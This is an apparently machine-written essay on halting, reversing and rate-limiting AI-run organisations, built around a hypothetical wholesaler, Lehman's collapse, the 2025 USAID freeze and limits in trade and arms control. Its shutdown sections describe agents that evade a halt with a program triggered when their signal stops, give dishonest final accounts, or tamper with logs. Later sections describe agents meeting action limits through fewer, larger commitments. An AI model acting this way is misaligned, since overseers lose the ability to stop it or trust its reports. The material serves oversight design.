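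To check whether purchase 541 arrived, the wholesaler has to ask the supplier to look it up. Some payment services accept a unique reference with each request and ignore a second request with the same reference, so a customer who is unsure whether a request went through can safely send it again. The wholesaler could ask its suppliers to treat purchase numbers this way.

Whether a log survives a halt depends partly on how principals carry out the halt. Crewroom hands each entry to the operating system, so the entry survives if somebody kills the harness. But the operating system may keep the entry in memory for a while before writing it to disk, so a power cut could still erase it. Forcing every entry onto the disk is safer but slower.

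### 600 purchases and 540 log entries

Suppose the wholesaler doesn't follow the write-ahead rule. Its purchasing agent sends purchases first, keeps the details in working memory and writes them up in batches. At five o'clock on Wednesday the principals order a halt, and the wholesaler shuts down everything at once, including the mailbox that receives the suppliers' confirmations. It has sent 600 purchases, but the log has only 540 entries. At 25 purchases an hour, the missing 60, worth $60,000, are the ones it made after about 2:36 that afternoon.

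At nine on Thursday, the principals order the wholesaler to cancel everything it bought on Wednesday. This time the logins still work. An agent finds 140 Wednesday purchases in the log, cancels them all within a minute and reports 140 out of 140. There were actually 200 purchases, but the firm's only other evidence of the remaining 60 is in the closed mailbox, and nobody reading the report has a reason to open it. The cancellation windows for those 60 close between 2:36 and five o'clock on Thursday, and the principals don't learn of the missed purchases until the furniture arrives the following week.

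How much of this they could have avoided depends on whether the wholesaler closed the mailbox by suspending it or by deleting it. If the wholesaler suspended it, somebody could reopen it on Thursday morning, read the confirmations and cancel all 60 purchases within minutes. If the wholesaler deleted it, a clerk has to ask the suppliers. Suppose there are 40 of them and she can call ten an hour. If she starts at nine, she finishes at one, before the first cancellation window closes, and can cancel everything. If she starts at one, she finishes at five and cancels about 42 of the 60 in time on average, assuming the purchases are spread evenly among the suppliers.

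She will make these calls only if somebody notices the gap. The only clue is that the last log entry is from 2:36 and the halt was at five. If a busy purchasing agent appears to have done nothing for more than two hours, that is reason enough to make a phone call or two.

The missing entries also make it risky to lift the halt. An agent that resumes work from the log will find only 540 of the 600 planned purchases and may make the other 60 again, bringing the actual total to 660. *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicate effects among the typical failures of agents that act on the outside world.

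If the agent had logged each purchase before sending it, the halt would have left at most one purchase uncertain, or ten if ten agents had been buying in parallel. The wholesaler's risk therefore came from the agent's habit of logging in batches, which began long before Wednesday. The halt still prevented part of the reversal, because the agent would otherwise have logged the 60 purchases in its next batch.

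### The order of volatility and pulling the plug

Investigators who examine a computer after a break-in also have to decide whether to stop it before they know what they will need. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise system administrators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. They call this the order of volatility. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

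1. the processor's registers and cache
2. memory, including the list of running programs and the state of the network
3. temporary files
4. the disk
5. logs kept on other machines
6. the physical set-up and the layout of the network
7. archives

An organisation that wants to reverse its actions needs to prioritise items by how soon they stop being useful for the reversal, which can be long before they disappear. For example, a supplier may keep its record of a purchase for years but allow cancellation for only a day.

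Investigators have long disagreed about whether to cut power to a compromised machine. Doing so preserves the disk but wipes the memory, which may hold the only available key to an encrypted disk. An orderly shutdown lets programs save their work, but it also changes files. Leaving the machine on keeps its memory available, but the intruder may still be active, and the investigator's own tools alter some of the data they are meant to copy.

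Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting down a machine before evidence collection is complete, because much of the evidence may be lost and the attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy it. The second reason applies only to an orderly shutdown, since a machine that suddenly loses power doesn't run its shutdown scripts. They also recommend cutting off outside access that could be used to change the machine, but an attacker may have installed a "deadman switch" that wipes evidence when the machine goes offline.

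The 2002 guidelines are practical advice for catching attackers and producing evidence for a court, and they report no experiment. Some of the difficulty has since eased. Operators can often freeze a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and then copy its memory. An AI agent's working memory is also mostly text, so a harness can keep saving it to another machine with little overhead. Operators who haven't made such arrangements before the halt still face the old dilemma.

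### When to stop at once

An instant stop is easiest to justify when saving the records first would allow more damage than the records could help reverse. Suppose the wholesaler would need ten seconds to write up its 60 missing purchases before stopping. At its normal pace, it would make less than a tenth of a purchase in that time, so waiting would do almost no harm. But a faulty agent making 50 purchases a second would add 500, worth $500,000, while saving the details of purchases worth $60,000. The principals might be able to cancel many of the new purchases, but only if suppliers accepted hundreds of cancellations. Some actions, such as publishing customers' private data, can't be cancelled at all.

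Delaying a halt to save records can also destroy them. If an agent is deleting the log, it removes more entries the longer it runs, and a sudden power cut preserves whatever is left. The power cut may even help recover entries already deleted, because many systems only mark the space as free and leave the data there until something overwrites it.

An orderly halt also requires trusting the software being halted. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators not to trust the programs on a compromised machine, and the same caution applies to an agent that has ten seconds to write its final account. A dishonest agent could leave some of the 60 purchases out, or use the time to make them harder to cancel.

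In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026), a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, proposes that an independent checker confirm that everything has stopped. In an emergency, Lu supports stopping instantly and checking afterwards, so that the check does not delay the shutdown. But Lu also points out that an agent could set up a program that starts a task as soon as the agent's regular signal stops. The people in charge must disable that task before they stop the agent, which they can do only if they know about it.

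An organisation can make this choice easier by continuously copying its log to a machine that its agents can't alter. The principals can then stop the agents instantly and still have nearly all the records. The copy doesn't help with credentials or cancellation windows, so an instant stop can still make reversal harder. Tallam suggests making audit records tamper-evident, so the principals would know not to trust an altered log, but this wouldn't restore the missing entries.

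### What agent software does with running tools

A user who presses Stop expects the agent's current action to stop too. Joshi tested on Crewroom whether it does, using a scripted stand-in for the AI model. In each test, the agent started a 30-second command and was interrupted about four seconds in. Joshi ran each kind of test three times.

| Interruption | What the harness recorded | What the command did |
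|---|---|---|
| Killing the harness outright | Outcome unknown, check before repeating | Stopped |
| Pressing Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt | Aborted before completion | Ran to the end |

The more forceful method left a more accurate record than Ctrl-C did. After Ctrl-C, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command kept running and finished about 26 seconds later. In a single further test, the harness reported that a command with a three-second time limit had timed out, but that command also ran to completion.

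A false "aborted" status hinders a later reversal more than "unknown" does. Suppose the halted command was submitting 20 purchases. A principal who reads "unknown" will check with the suppliers, while one who reads "aborted" will conclude there is nothing to cancel.

Killing the harness isn't always safer, however. Joshi saw crashes in other harnesses leave the tool's own process running, so that an action with an unknown outcome completed later. Joshi also describes a possible fault, not confirmed by a test, in which a restart resumes work that a person had deliberately stopped. Principals who restart an agent to have it cancel purchases could find it buying again.

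This is weak evidence about agent software in general, because one developer tested their own private program, in one mode, with three runs of each main test. It is better evidence that such faults are easy to miss, since the software failed even though Joshi had written down the correct behaviour in advance. Stops are also not rare. In logs of one person's use of Crewroom, the person stopped 40 pieces of work, while 320 ran to completion.

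### Shutting down everything an agent has started

A complete halt must also stop any work that an agent has delegated or scheduled. For agents undergoing safety tests, Lu proposes a "coordinated shutdown". The test environment records everything each agent starts or delegates, including the permissions involved, and stores the record where the agents can't change it. At shutdown, a controller uses this record to find and cancel the related work, disable the schedules and revoke access. The independent checker then looks for anything still running or able to restart.

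Making such a halt complete requires a list of what the agents set in motion, and a reversal would also need one. Lu notes that without a complete list, a shutdown may also have to interrupt unrelated work.

The two aims conflict over revoking access. Lu has good reason to include revocation, because an agent that keeps its logins might start again, but a reversal needs some access. If the wholesaler wants to give up its right to buy but keep its right to cancel, it should arrange this with its suppliers before any halt.

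Lu offers design patterns and no experiment, so there is no measurement of how long a coordinated shutdown takes or how much it misses.

### Holding actions back until release

Since outside effects are so hard to undo, software can delay them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built Cordon, a system that sits between an agent and its tools. Cordon applies the agent's file edits to a separate copy and holds its messages in an outbox. It checks the task as a whole, records everything it is about to make final, and only then updates the real files and releases the messages.

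After a crash, Cordon's next step depends on how far the task had got:

- If no command has run, it abandons the task.
- If some commands have run, it asks a person to review the task, because it can't establish how far they got.
- If it was still checking the task, it checks again.
- If it had written its list of final changes, it completes the file changes when the files still match the list, and rolls them back when they don't.

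Messages still in the outbox stay there. Cordon resends a message it has already released only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the message for an audit or a compensating action. The wholesaler faced the same gap with purchase 541, but Cordon narrows it to the moment of release.

If the wholesaler held each day's purchases in an outbox until five o'clock, a halt at half past four on Wednesday would leave that day's purchases unsent. Somebody could then reverse them by emptying the outbox, without involving any supplier, but would have to do so before restarting the system, or the purchases could still go out. Holding purchases would also mean that every one reached its supplier later, and some goods might have sold out by then.

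Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks given to agents running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each task contained a harmful step, such as leaking a password or deleting many files. Cordon caught the harmful effect before release in all 45, while strategies based on existing defences caught 14. They also found that tasks took 31 seconds on average when a reviewer approved every request, compared with 26 without Cordon.

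The second test is closer to an order to reverse. The researchers scripted five tasks in which an agent took a bad step, with no AI model involved, and ran 15 trials to check whether work could continue after a rollback. With Cordon, which took about four thousandths of a second to roll back, work could continue in all 15. With the best of three methods based on Git, a version-tracking system, it could continue in 12. That method failed when the bad step had changed file permissions that Git doesn't restore. These trials show that software can undo local changes quickly if it prepares beforehand. The researchers didn't interrupt Cordon while it was releasing messages, which is when a halt would do the wholesaler most harm.

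### How rare rollback is

Rollback is one of six ways Tallam's architecture can intervene in an agent's work. Others include pausing the agent and narrowing its rights. In tests, the component that chooses among the six took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam didn't test the whole system on live agents, so the result shows how quickly software can decide on a rollback, but not whether the rollback would work.

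Most research on long-running agents doesn't cover rollback. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents*, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 27 have a rollback mechanism. Those 27 cover three different abilities: restoring an agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and undoing an effect that has already reached the outside world, such as a payment. The last is the hardest, and the survey finds that it is even rarer than rollback in general. These counts describe what researchers wrote about in a selected set of works, so they can't show how many commercial products can roll back their actions.

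The tests developers use give them little reason to change this. According to the survey, AppWorld and τ-bench, two well-known benchmarks for agents that use software tools, check whether an agent took the right action but not whether someone could trace and undo a wrong one. An agent that keeps no record of its purchases can therefore score as well as one that logs them all.

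## What was lost when human organisations were stopped at short notice?

The investment bank Lehman Brothers stopped most of its work within days in September 2008 because it had run out of money. A US government aid agency stopped most of its work within days after the government froze foreign aid in January 2025. The aid freeze is closer to a halt order, since the government had the money and chose to stop. Court papers and official reports record much of what followed in both cases.

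### Lehman's last weekend

Lehman was one of the four biggest investment banks in the United States. In August 2008 an executive suggested hiring bankruptcy lawyers as a precaution. The bank's chief legal officer refused, fearing that a leak would cause a bankruptcy. Lawyers began drafting the filing only on Thursday 11 September.

That Sunday, officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told Lehman's representatives to file for bankruptcy by midnight. Regulators then phoned the board and said the decision was the board's. The directors discussed whether a delay would allow better preparation, but they expected trouble making Monday's payments and voted to file.

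| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2008, 12:30 am in London | The US parent tells its UK companies that it can no longer pay their bills |
| 15 September, about 1:30 am in New York | The parent's lawyers start filing for bankruptcy |
| 15 September, 7:56 am in London | A court puts the UK companies into administration, a form of insolvency run by outside accountants |
| 22 September | Barclays completes its purchase of the US brokerage |
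| 13 November | By now, 733,000 derivative trades have ended |
| 21 February 2009 | The US and UK computer networks separate |
| October 2025 | The administration of the main UK company ends |

### How one filing ended 733,000 trades

Lehman had more than 900,000 open derivative trades, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The New York Fed economists Fleming and Sarkar report in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that the parent company had guaranteed nearly all of these trades, and that the standard contract treats a guarantor's bankruptcy as a default. Some trades therefore ended automatically when the parent filed, and the counterparty (the party on the other side) could end others by giving notice. One Lehman company that had signed such trades did not itself file for bankruptcy until 3 October.

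US bankruptcy law normally makes creditors wait, under a rule called the automatic stay. Miller (2009), who had led Lehman's bankruptcy lawyers, argued that this gives a firm time to preserve the value of its assets. But derivatives are exempt from the stay (Metrick 2019), so Lehman's counterparties could act without waiting for the court.

When a counterparty ends a trade, the two sides have to settle what the trade was worth, mainly by what it would cost to replace. In a panic, a firm can lose money under that rule even on trades that cancel out. Suppose one bank owes Lehman $10 million on a trade, and Lehman owes a second bank $10 million on a matching trade. Nervous dealers will pay only $8 million to take over a position worth $10 million, and they charge $12 million to provide one. The first bank therefore calculates that it owes Lehman $8 million, while the second claims $12 million.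 The two trades balanced before the filing, but Lehman is now down $4 million, although interest rates haven't moved.

Many counterparties that owed Lehman money chose not to end their trades and stopped making the regular payments, on the grounds that Lehman had defaulted. Lehman's estate (what remained of the firm in bankruptcy) had to ask the court for a procedure to sell these trades or end them by agreement.

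Ending a trade was much quicker than settling it. Lehman's estate had settled 6% of its derivative contracts by July 2009, 46% by September 2010 and 84% by the end of 2012. Part of the delay came from working out which trades it had. Fleming and Sarkar found that the estate had variously reported 906,000, 930,000 and 1,178,000 trades.

### How much would a slower filing have saved?

Alvarez & Marsal, the firm advising Lehman's estate, estimated that the hurried bankruptcy filing had destroyed $50 billion to $75 billion in value. According to ABA Journal's *‘Chaotic’ Lehman Bankruptcy Cost up to $75B in Value*, the firm said that a delay of a few weeks would have let Lehman transfer or unwind its derivatives. The Independent reported that the firm attributed $50 billion of the loss to derivatives.

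That figure is probably too high. Bryan Marsal, the firm's co-founder, later said that the estate had lost 70% of the $48 billion that counterparties owed it on derivatives, or about $34 billion. Fleming and Sarkar report that Lehman's derivatives companies had $21 billion more in assets than in liabilities when they failed, so a loss of $50 billion would have left them $29 billion short. They also cite an opposing view, that the estate lost little on derivatives in the end because the court threw out some inflated claims. Miller did not think the rush had harmed the estate, but he conceded that more notice might have kept about $500 million of collateral out of JPMorgan's hands, and that an orderly sale of contracts would have raised more.

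The estimate also assumes that Lehman could have stayed open for those weeks. Four days before the filing, managers told the board that the bank's ready cash would fall from $42 billion to $30 billion that day, and by the weekend it could not fund its European business for Monday. Without a lender, Lehman would have defaulted anyway, and its counterparties would have had the same right to end their trades. The filing therefore foreclosed an orderly unwinding only if someone, most likely the government, would have paid for one. Planning earlier would have cost far less than a rescue, but the plans might have leaked.

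A later estimate, published in 2019 by Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, also covers losses to creditors and clients. It put the value destroyed at $46 billion to $63 billion and gave four main sources, but did not try to separate out the losses caused by haste. The last column below is therefore a judgement based on when and how each loss arose.

| Source of loss | Amount | Would a slower closure have avoided it? |
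|---|---|---|
| Lost relationships with companies whose shares Lehman had sold to investors | $23 billion | Probably not, as any closure would have ended them |
| Falling earnings or share value in the six months before the filing | Up to $19 billion | No, as this came first |
| The cost to creditors of having their money tied up | $15 billion | In part |
| Professional fees and other expenses | $6 billion | In part |

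On this count, at most $21 billion of the losses came from sources that a slower closure could have reduced. The count gives no separate figure for the terminated derivatives. Some of what the estate lost on them went to the counterparties, so that value was lost to Lehman's creditors but not destroyed. The long process also benefited creditors, who eventually recovered a third or more of their claims, against an early estimate of 10%, largely because asset prices rebounded while they waited.

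### Shared computers and missing owners

The PwC accountants who took over Lehman's main UK company had less than 24 hours' access to its people and information before their appointment, according to PwC's *Joint Administrators' Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008). They had little previous involvement with the bank and controlled only its London facilities, while the systems they needed also ran in New York.

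Lehman had built its computer systems for the whole group, without regard to which company owned what. The UK companies used more than 2,000 applications. PwC's *Joint Administrators’ progress report* (2009) describes how the data needed to unwind their trades sat in several countries, mixed with the data of other Lehman companies. Nobody was sure who owned the core applications. This had hardly mattered until the bankruptcy, after which each company answered to its own creditors and some of the systems belonged to competitors that had bought parts of the business.

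The administrators had to negotiate for access they would have had automatically a week earlier. They reached a service agreement with the US parent in November 2008. In January they learned that the US and UK networks were about to separate. More than 110 people worked to keep the connections the administrators still needed, and testing took four weekends. The work succeeded, so the administrators lost time and money but no data.

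Clients also had to wait for their assets. The UK company held about $35 billion of hedge funds' assets when it failed, and had returned $13.3 billion by the time the administrators proposed a deal to release another $11 billion, according to City AM's *Lehman administrator set to give creditors $11bn in assets*.

In New York, Lehman's estate sold its core business to Barclays within a week. The sale let customers' accounts move to a solvent firm, which a slower sale might not have done. But Tony Lomas, one of the UK administrators, argued in The Independent's *Untangling Lehman's assets* that the US estate also gave away information it needed to work out who was owed what. Lomas was not neutral, since he had kept the London data and was comparing his own work with a rival's. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that acted for Lehman, says that because the sale was rushed, Barclays also received an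 extra $5 billion of securities by mistake.

### A one-day wait for counterparties

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created another way to close a large financial firm, which lets a government agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), take it over. Counterparties must then wait until five o'clock on the next business day before ending a derivative because of the takeover. If the FDIC transfers the trade to a solvent company by then, they lose the right to end it on those grounds. The FDIC must transfer all of a counterparty's trades or none, so it can't keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest.

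A US law that pauses counterparties' right to end trades with a failed bank may not bind a counterparty whose contract is under English law. From 2014 the largest banks therefore agreed to respect such pauses across borders, and in 2017 US regulators required them to write the pauses into their contracts. The regulators also limited the right to end a trade because an affiliated company had failed, a right that many of Lehman's counterparties had used.

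Nobody knows how well this would work. The US authorities have never used the Dodd-Frank procedure, and when Credit Suisse was close to collapse in 2023, the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS instead. One day is also far less than the few weeks Lehman's advisers said they needed. It may be enough to move a whole set of trades to a new owner, but not to unwind them one by one. On the Sunday before Lehman filed, the big dealers opened a special session to cancel out their offsetting trades, but hardly anyone traded.

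A pause that starts with the takeover also does not stop counterparties from leaving before it. In Lehman's last days, some counterparties moved their trades to other dealers, and Fleming and Sarkar note that this drained Lehman's cash because it lost the collateral attached to those trades. Counterparties who expect a pause have a reason to leave even earlier.

### The aid freeze of January 2025

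The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid charities, companies and other bodies to run aid programmes abroad. A new administration ordered the agency to stop most of that work during a review of whether the programmes served US interests.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | The president orders a 90-day pause in foreign development aid |
| 24 January | The State Department calls for stop-work orders on existing awards, with an exemption for emergency food |
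| 10 February | USAID's inspector general warns about stranded food and lost oversight |
| 13 February | A federal judge temporarily lifts the blanket freeze on existing awards |
| 5 March | The Supreme Court declines to block an order to pay for finished work |
| 10 March | The judge orders payment for work done before 13 February, but does not revive cancelled awards |
| 11 March | USAID staff destroy classified papers at the agency's old offices |
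| 14 March | Another judge refuses to intervene over the papers |

The government had a reason to move fast, because staff who oppose a review can use any notice to commit the money first. In late January USAID's acting head put dozens of senior officials on leave, alleging that they had tried to get round the president's order.

In a notice on 10 February, the inspector general warned that more than $489 million of food in ports, in transit and in warehouses was at risk of spoiling, needing unplanned storage or going astray. Emergency food was exempt, but staff cuts and confusion over what the exemption covered had held it up. The inspector general also said there was little way to oversee $8.2 billion of humanitarian money that the agency had promised but not yet paid out (Defense One, 2025). The White House fired the inspector general the next day.

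The best-documented loss is much smaller than the $489 million of food that was at risk. In July the government confirmed that it would destroy about 500 tonnes of emergency biscuits, bought for some $800,000, which were about to expire in a Dubai warehouse. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the rest. In May, USAID's inspector general was still examining how the agency was closing out its awards and disposing of what it owned abroad (USAID OIG, 2025).

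### What the courts could restore

The courts could restore money more easily than programmes. The judge could order the government to pay aid groups for work they had done before the freeze. By 10 March, however, the government had finished its review and cancelled most of USAID's programmes, and the judge did not reverse the cancellations. The judge also ordered the government to spend what Congress had set aside for aid. The government appealed, and in late September the Supreme Court let it withhold about $4 billion. The government's authority to spend that money expired days later, so even a win for the aid groups a month after the ruling might have come too late.

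Restoring personnel was even harder. An association of USAID contractors asked a court to put its members back on the terms they had before the president took office, and the judge refused on 6 March.

Only some of these losses came from the speed of the stop. With a few weeks' notice, shipments already at sea could have reached a staffed warehouse. The cancelled programmes would have ended under a slow closure too. The unpaid bills came from a decision to withhold payment for finished work, which was avoidable however fast the halt. Staff cuts are the hardest to classify because the government was dismantling the agency during the pause. A 90-day pause that kept the staff in place would probably have stranded less food, but nobody has measured how much.

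### The shredded papers

On 10 March Erica Carr, USAID's acting executive secretary, emailed staff about clearing safes at the agency's former headquarters the next day. She told them to "shred as many documents first" and keep the burn bags in reserve. According to BusinessWorld, unions already suing to undo the agency's dismantling told the court that the email suggested a rapid, large-scale destruction of records, which could include evidence in their case.

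Carr gave a more ordinary explanation in a sworn statement for the government, saying that USAID had to empty the building by 31 March for a new tenant. According to Carr, the papers were old classified documents, mostly copies or briefing material, and other agencies or electronic systems held the originals. Staff had not destroyed personnel records or papers on current classified programmes. In *Personal Services Contractor Association v. Donald Trump, et al* (2025), Judge Carl Nichols of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found this account credible. He noted that the contractors' association had not disputed any of it or shown that old classified papers were relevant to its case.

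The ruling makes a serious loss look unlikely, but it rests on the agency's own description of papers that no longer existed. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns for access to government records, reported that the government promised on the evening of 11 March to destroy nothing more without notice. By then the day's shredding was over. If Carr's account is right, the agency was discarding paper because it was giving up its office, and no one was trying to obstruct a reversal. An organisation can lose records weeks after it has stopped, through routine tidying that nobody connects with the halt.

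### What would be different for an AI-run organisation

Some of Lehman's troubles came from depending on people. The UK administrators cut more than 800 jobs in two weeks and had to arrange incentives to keep key employees. By the following spring they relied on a core of 60 of the original 720 computer staff. An AI-run organisation can save its agents with their memory and restart them after the halt, so it doesn't lose them to other employers. If the administrators had been able to restart a trading desk's agents and question them, having only 24 hours would have been less of a handicap.

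Even when data has been copied, there can be disputes over who may use the copies. Several AI-run companies in one group might share a database, a set of logins and an account with their AI model's supplier. If the parent stops paying for that account, its subsidiaries stop operating too, much as Lehman's UK companies did within hours of losing the parent's cash. Each company's new managers may then claim the same data.

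An AI-run organisation also cannot restore what belongs to someone else. Suppose the wholesaler has 30 long-term supply contracts, each of which lets the supplier leave if the wholesaler stops trading. The principals halt it on Wednesday evening and restart it on Thursday morning, with every agent and record intact. Since the contracts were signed, market prices have risen for half of the goods and fallen for the other half. The 15 suppliers who can now sell elsewhere for more have already given notice, while the wholesaler keeps paying the remaining 15 more than the market price.

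## How can a limit on activity be met by fewer, larger actions?

Principals who want to avoid the damage of a sudden halt may tell an organisation to slow down instead. But a limit on the number of actions does not restrict their size, so an organisation that still has to meet its old target can put the same volume into fewer, larger actions.

Suppose the wholesaler's principals limit it to 100 purchases a week, a tenth of its usual 1,000, but leave its spending target at $1 million a week. It can follow both instructions only by making larger purchases, so it starts buying $10,000 of goods at a time instead of $1,000. That may be what the principals had in mind if they wanted less paperwork, but if they were worried about how much furniture was piling up, the limit hasn't helped.

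A limit on operating time likewise leaves the pace unrestricted. If the principals let the wholesaler buy only between nine and eleven, it can make 100 purchases an hour instead of its usual 25 and still reach 200 a day. The faster pace also makes the purchases harder to cancel. After the halt that included giving up the logins, the clerk could still cancel 80 of the day's 200 purchases by phone. If the wholesaler had made all 200 by eleven, every cancellation window would have closed by eleven the next day, and she could have canceled only 20.

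### One contract on Monday morning

Larger purchases do little harm by themselves. At 20 purchases a day, the wholesaler has placed $200,000 of orders by Monday evening, or 20% of the week's spending, the same as with 200 small ones. If the principals then tell it to switch from garden furniture to heaters, 80% of the week's money is still unspent, and it can cancel what it bought that day.

Suppose it signs a single $1 million contract for garden furniture at nine on Monday, with no right to cancel. It has used only one of its 100 permitted purchases, but when the order to switch arrives that evening, 100% of the week's spending is already committed.

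The number of purchases matters most when it is very small. If a firm divides the week's spending into *n* equal purchases and places one at the start of each of *n* equal periods, the share it has already committed at a random moment in the week is, on average,

(*n* + 1) / 2*n*

That comes to 50.05% for 1,000 purchases, 50.5% for 100, 60% for five and 100% for one. The principals therefore lose almost no flexibility when the number of purchases falls from 1,000 to 100, but a great deal when it falls from five to one. The formula assumes even spacing, which a weekly limit doesn't require. A wholesaler that makes all 100 purchases on Monday morning has committed everything by Tuesday morning, when the last cancellation windows close.

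A single contract also leaves only one point at which anybody can change course. An agent that notices on Tuesday that chairs aren't selling can leave them out of Wednesday's purchases, but not out of a contract it signed on Monday. It also can't easily drop part of the contract. Suppose 30% of the goods are shelving and extension cables that would suit a heater business. With separate purchases, the wholesaler could keep those and cancel whatever else is still cancellable, but under a single contract the supplier can insist on all or nothing. The supplier may also have turned away other customers to fill such a large contract, and will want compensation. If it charges 15% for a release, getting out costs $150,000.

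The contract may also outlast the limit. A one-year deal for $1 million a week counts as one purchase but commits the wholesaler to spending $52 million, so an order meant to slow its purchasing could leave it with larger commitments than before.

### Why fewer actions can be easier to control

There is a good argument that consolidation makes purchasing easier to oversee. A reviewer with ten hours a week to check the wholesaler's purchasing has 36 seconds for each of 1,000 purchases, which is too little for a proper review, or six minutes for each of 100. If there is only one contract, she can spend all ten hours on it, enough to read every clause and ask for a right to cancel. A single contract also means one log entry and one supplier to phone, so people are unlikely to overlook it, as they could with 60 small purchases.

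This only helps if she reviews the contract before the wholesaler signs it and has the power to refuse it. Reading it afterwards only tells the principals what they are already committed to. She is also better able to catch bad purchases than good ones that will soon be unwanted, because on Monday morning she may know nothing about heaters. For most principals, 100 purchases of $10,000 spread over the week seem a better compromise than either extreme. She gets ten times as long to review each purchase, and the average share committed rises by less than half a percentage point.

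### The race to fish

The best-known case of people working faster under a limit is fishing, although the limit there is mainly on the catch. Managers often set a total for the whole fleet and close the season when the boats reach it. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe how the resulting competition shortens the season and causes ecological damage and economic waste. In a companion article, *Slowing the race to fish*, they add that competitors overinvest in vessels and vessel size.

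The three economists say that the season gets shorter mainly because racing uses up the total sooner. A short season also makes a bigger boat worth more to its owner, so racing and short seasons probably reinforce each other. A shrinking season is therefore not a clean test of the effect of a limit on time.

They tested catch shares, which guarantee each participant a portion of the total catch, so that nobody gains by getting there first. They analysed 39 US fisheries and found that catch shares slowed the race. Smith told Mongabay (2017) that this was the first broad, systematic evidence of the effect. There were exceptions, since crews that catch several species may hurry through the minor ones to leave more time for the valuable ones. Slower fishing also doesn't settle the controversy over catch shares in the United States. Writing for Sea Grant, a US marine research programme, Birkenbach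 notes critics' complaint that they concentrate fishing rights in the hands of corporations and do nothing to protect stocks.

A wholesaler's only purchasing agent doesn't have to compete with other agents for purchases. But if ten agents share a limit of 100 purchases a week, and each has its own target, each has a reason to use up the allowance before the others do. The principals could remove that reason by giving every agent ten purchases of its own, but each agent would still have a reason to make its ten as large as possible.

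### Better cars and heavier trade in steel

From April 1981, a quota limited the number of Japanese cars entering the United States. Compact trucks had faced a 25% tariff since August 1980. Feenstra's *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (1988) compared the imported cars and trucks from 1979 to 1985 and found that the cars' quality improved substantially, while the change in the trucks' quality was ambiguous.

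Some invented prices show why a quota might have this effect when a tariff doesn't. Suppose a basic car costs $5,000 and a better one costs $10,000. A 25% tariff raises the prices to $6,250 and $12,500, so the better car still costs twice as much. A quota makes the right to import a car scarce. If that right is worth $1,000, the cars cost $6,000 and $11,000, and the better one now costs only 1.83 times as much, so more buyers choose it. Similarly, if a wholesaler can make only 100 purchases a week, each one is too valuable to use on $1,000 of chairs.

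Higher car prices don't by themselves prove that carmakers upgraded their cars, because a shortage also raises the price of an unchanged car. In an earlier study of the restriction, Feenstra found that import numbers met the limit and that prices rose unusually fast, and warned that price changes would mislead without an adjustment for quality. Comparing cars with trucks helps rule out causes that affected all Japanese vehicles, such as exchange rates, but can't rule out a change in what car buyers wanted.

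A limit on steel imports had a similar effect, though a much smaller one than the wholesaler's tenfold increase. Between 1969 and 1974, an agreement with Japan and the European Community limited the tonnage of steel they sent to the United States, but not its value. In *Quality Upgrading and Its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports 1969-74*, Boorstein and Feenstra separated changes in the mix of products from changes in price and supplier, and found that quality rose by 7.4%. The wholesaler's increase could be so much larger because a purchasing agent can enlarge an order just by typing a larger number, while steelmakers can't make every tonne ten times as valuable.

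Bigger or better units may also be a poor substitute for more units. Feenstra estimated that the car quota cost the US economy more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984. The later paper *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* argues that buyers valued the extra features at less than they would have before the quota. Similarly, a wholesaler that buys ten times as many chairs at a time may end up with more than it can sell.

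### Missiles and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement limited the Americans to 1,054 silos on land and 710 launch tubes on submarines, and the Soviets to 1,618 silos and 950 tubes. Each launcher counted once, however many warheads its missile carried. The number of warheads kept growing, and the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* concludes that this seriously reduced the value of the limits.

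The agreement's text, *1972 SALT I* (1972), bars both sides from converting launchers for light land-based missiles into launchers for heavy ones. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that both sides could still modernise launchers within set dimensions. The agreement therefore restricted the number of launchers and, to some extent, their size, but not the number of warheads.

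The United States had successfully tested multiple warheads before the talks opened in late 1969, so the limit did not lead to their invention. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, describes them as the only relevant US programme still under way. It also blames the Soviets for rejecting limits on them, though this is only one side's account. The number of warheads may therefore have grown about as much without the agreement, but the limit on launchers did nothing to prevent that growth.

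Negotiators later added a second limit. The framework they reached at Vladivostok in November 1974 allowed each side 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The second limit still counted carriers, so a missile with ten warheads used up no more of the allowance than a missile with three.

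### What AI agents do under limits

In experiments from 2026, AI agents did more in each step when steps were limited. The experiments all took place in software environments where nobody signed a contract, so they are evidence of batching but not of larger commitments.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained small Qwen models on AppWorld, where an agent can write a program that makes several calls to simulated apps in a single step. Although the prompt encouraged all the agents to combine calls, those trained only to succeed made about one call per step at every step budget. Agents trained to succeed within a budget made about 1.9 calls per step when they had ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32.

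Some of that difference may come from how the researchers calculated it. They averaged only the attempts that finished within budget, and under a tight budget an agent that combines calls is more likely to finish. The effect is also modest. An agent would have needed to make about five calls per step to fit as many into ten steps as into 32, so the limit on steps still reduced how much the agents could do by nearly as much as if they hadn't combined calls.

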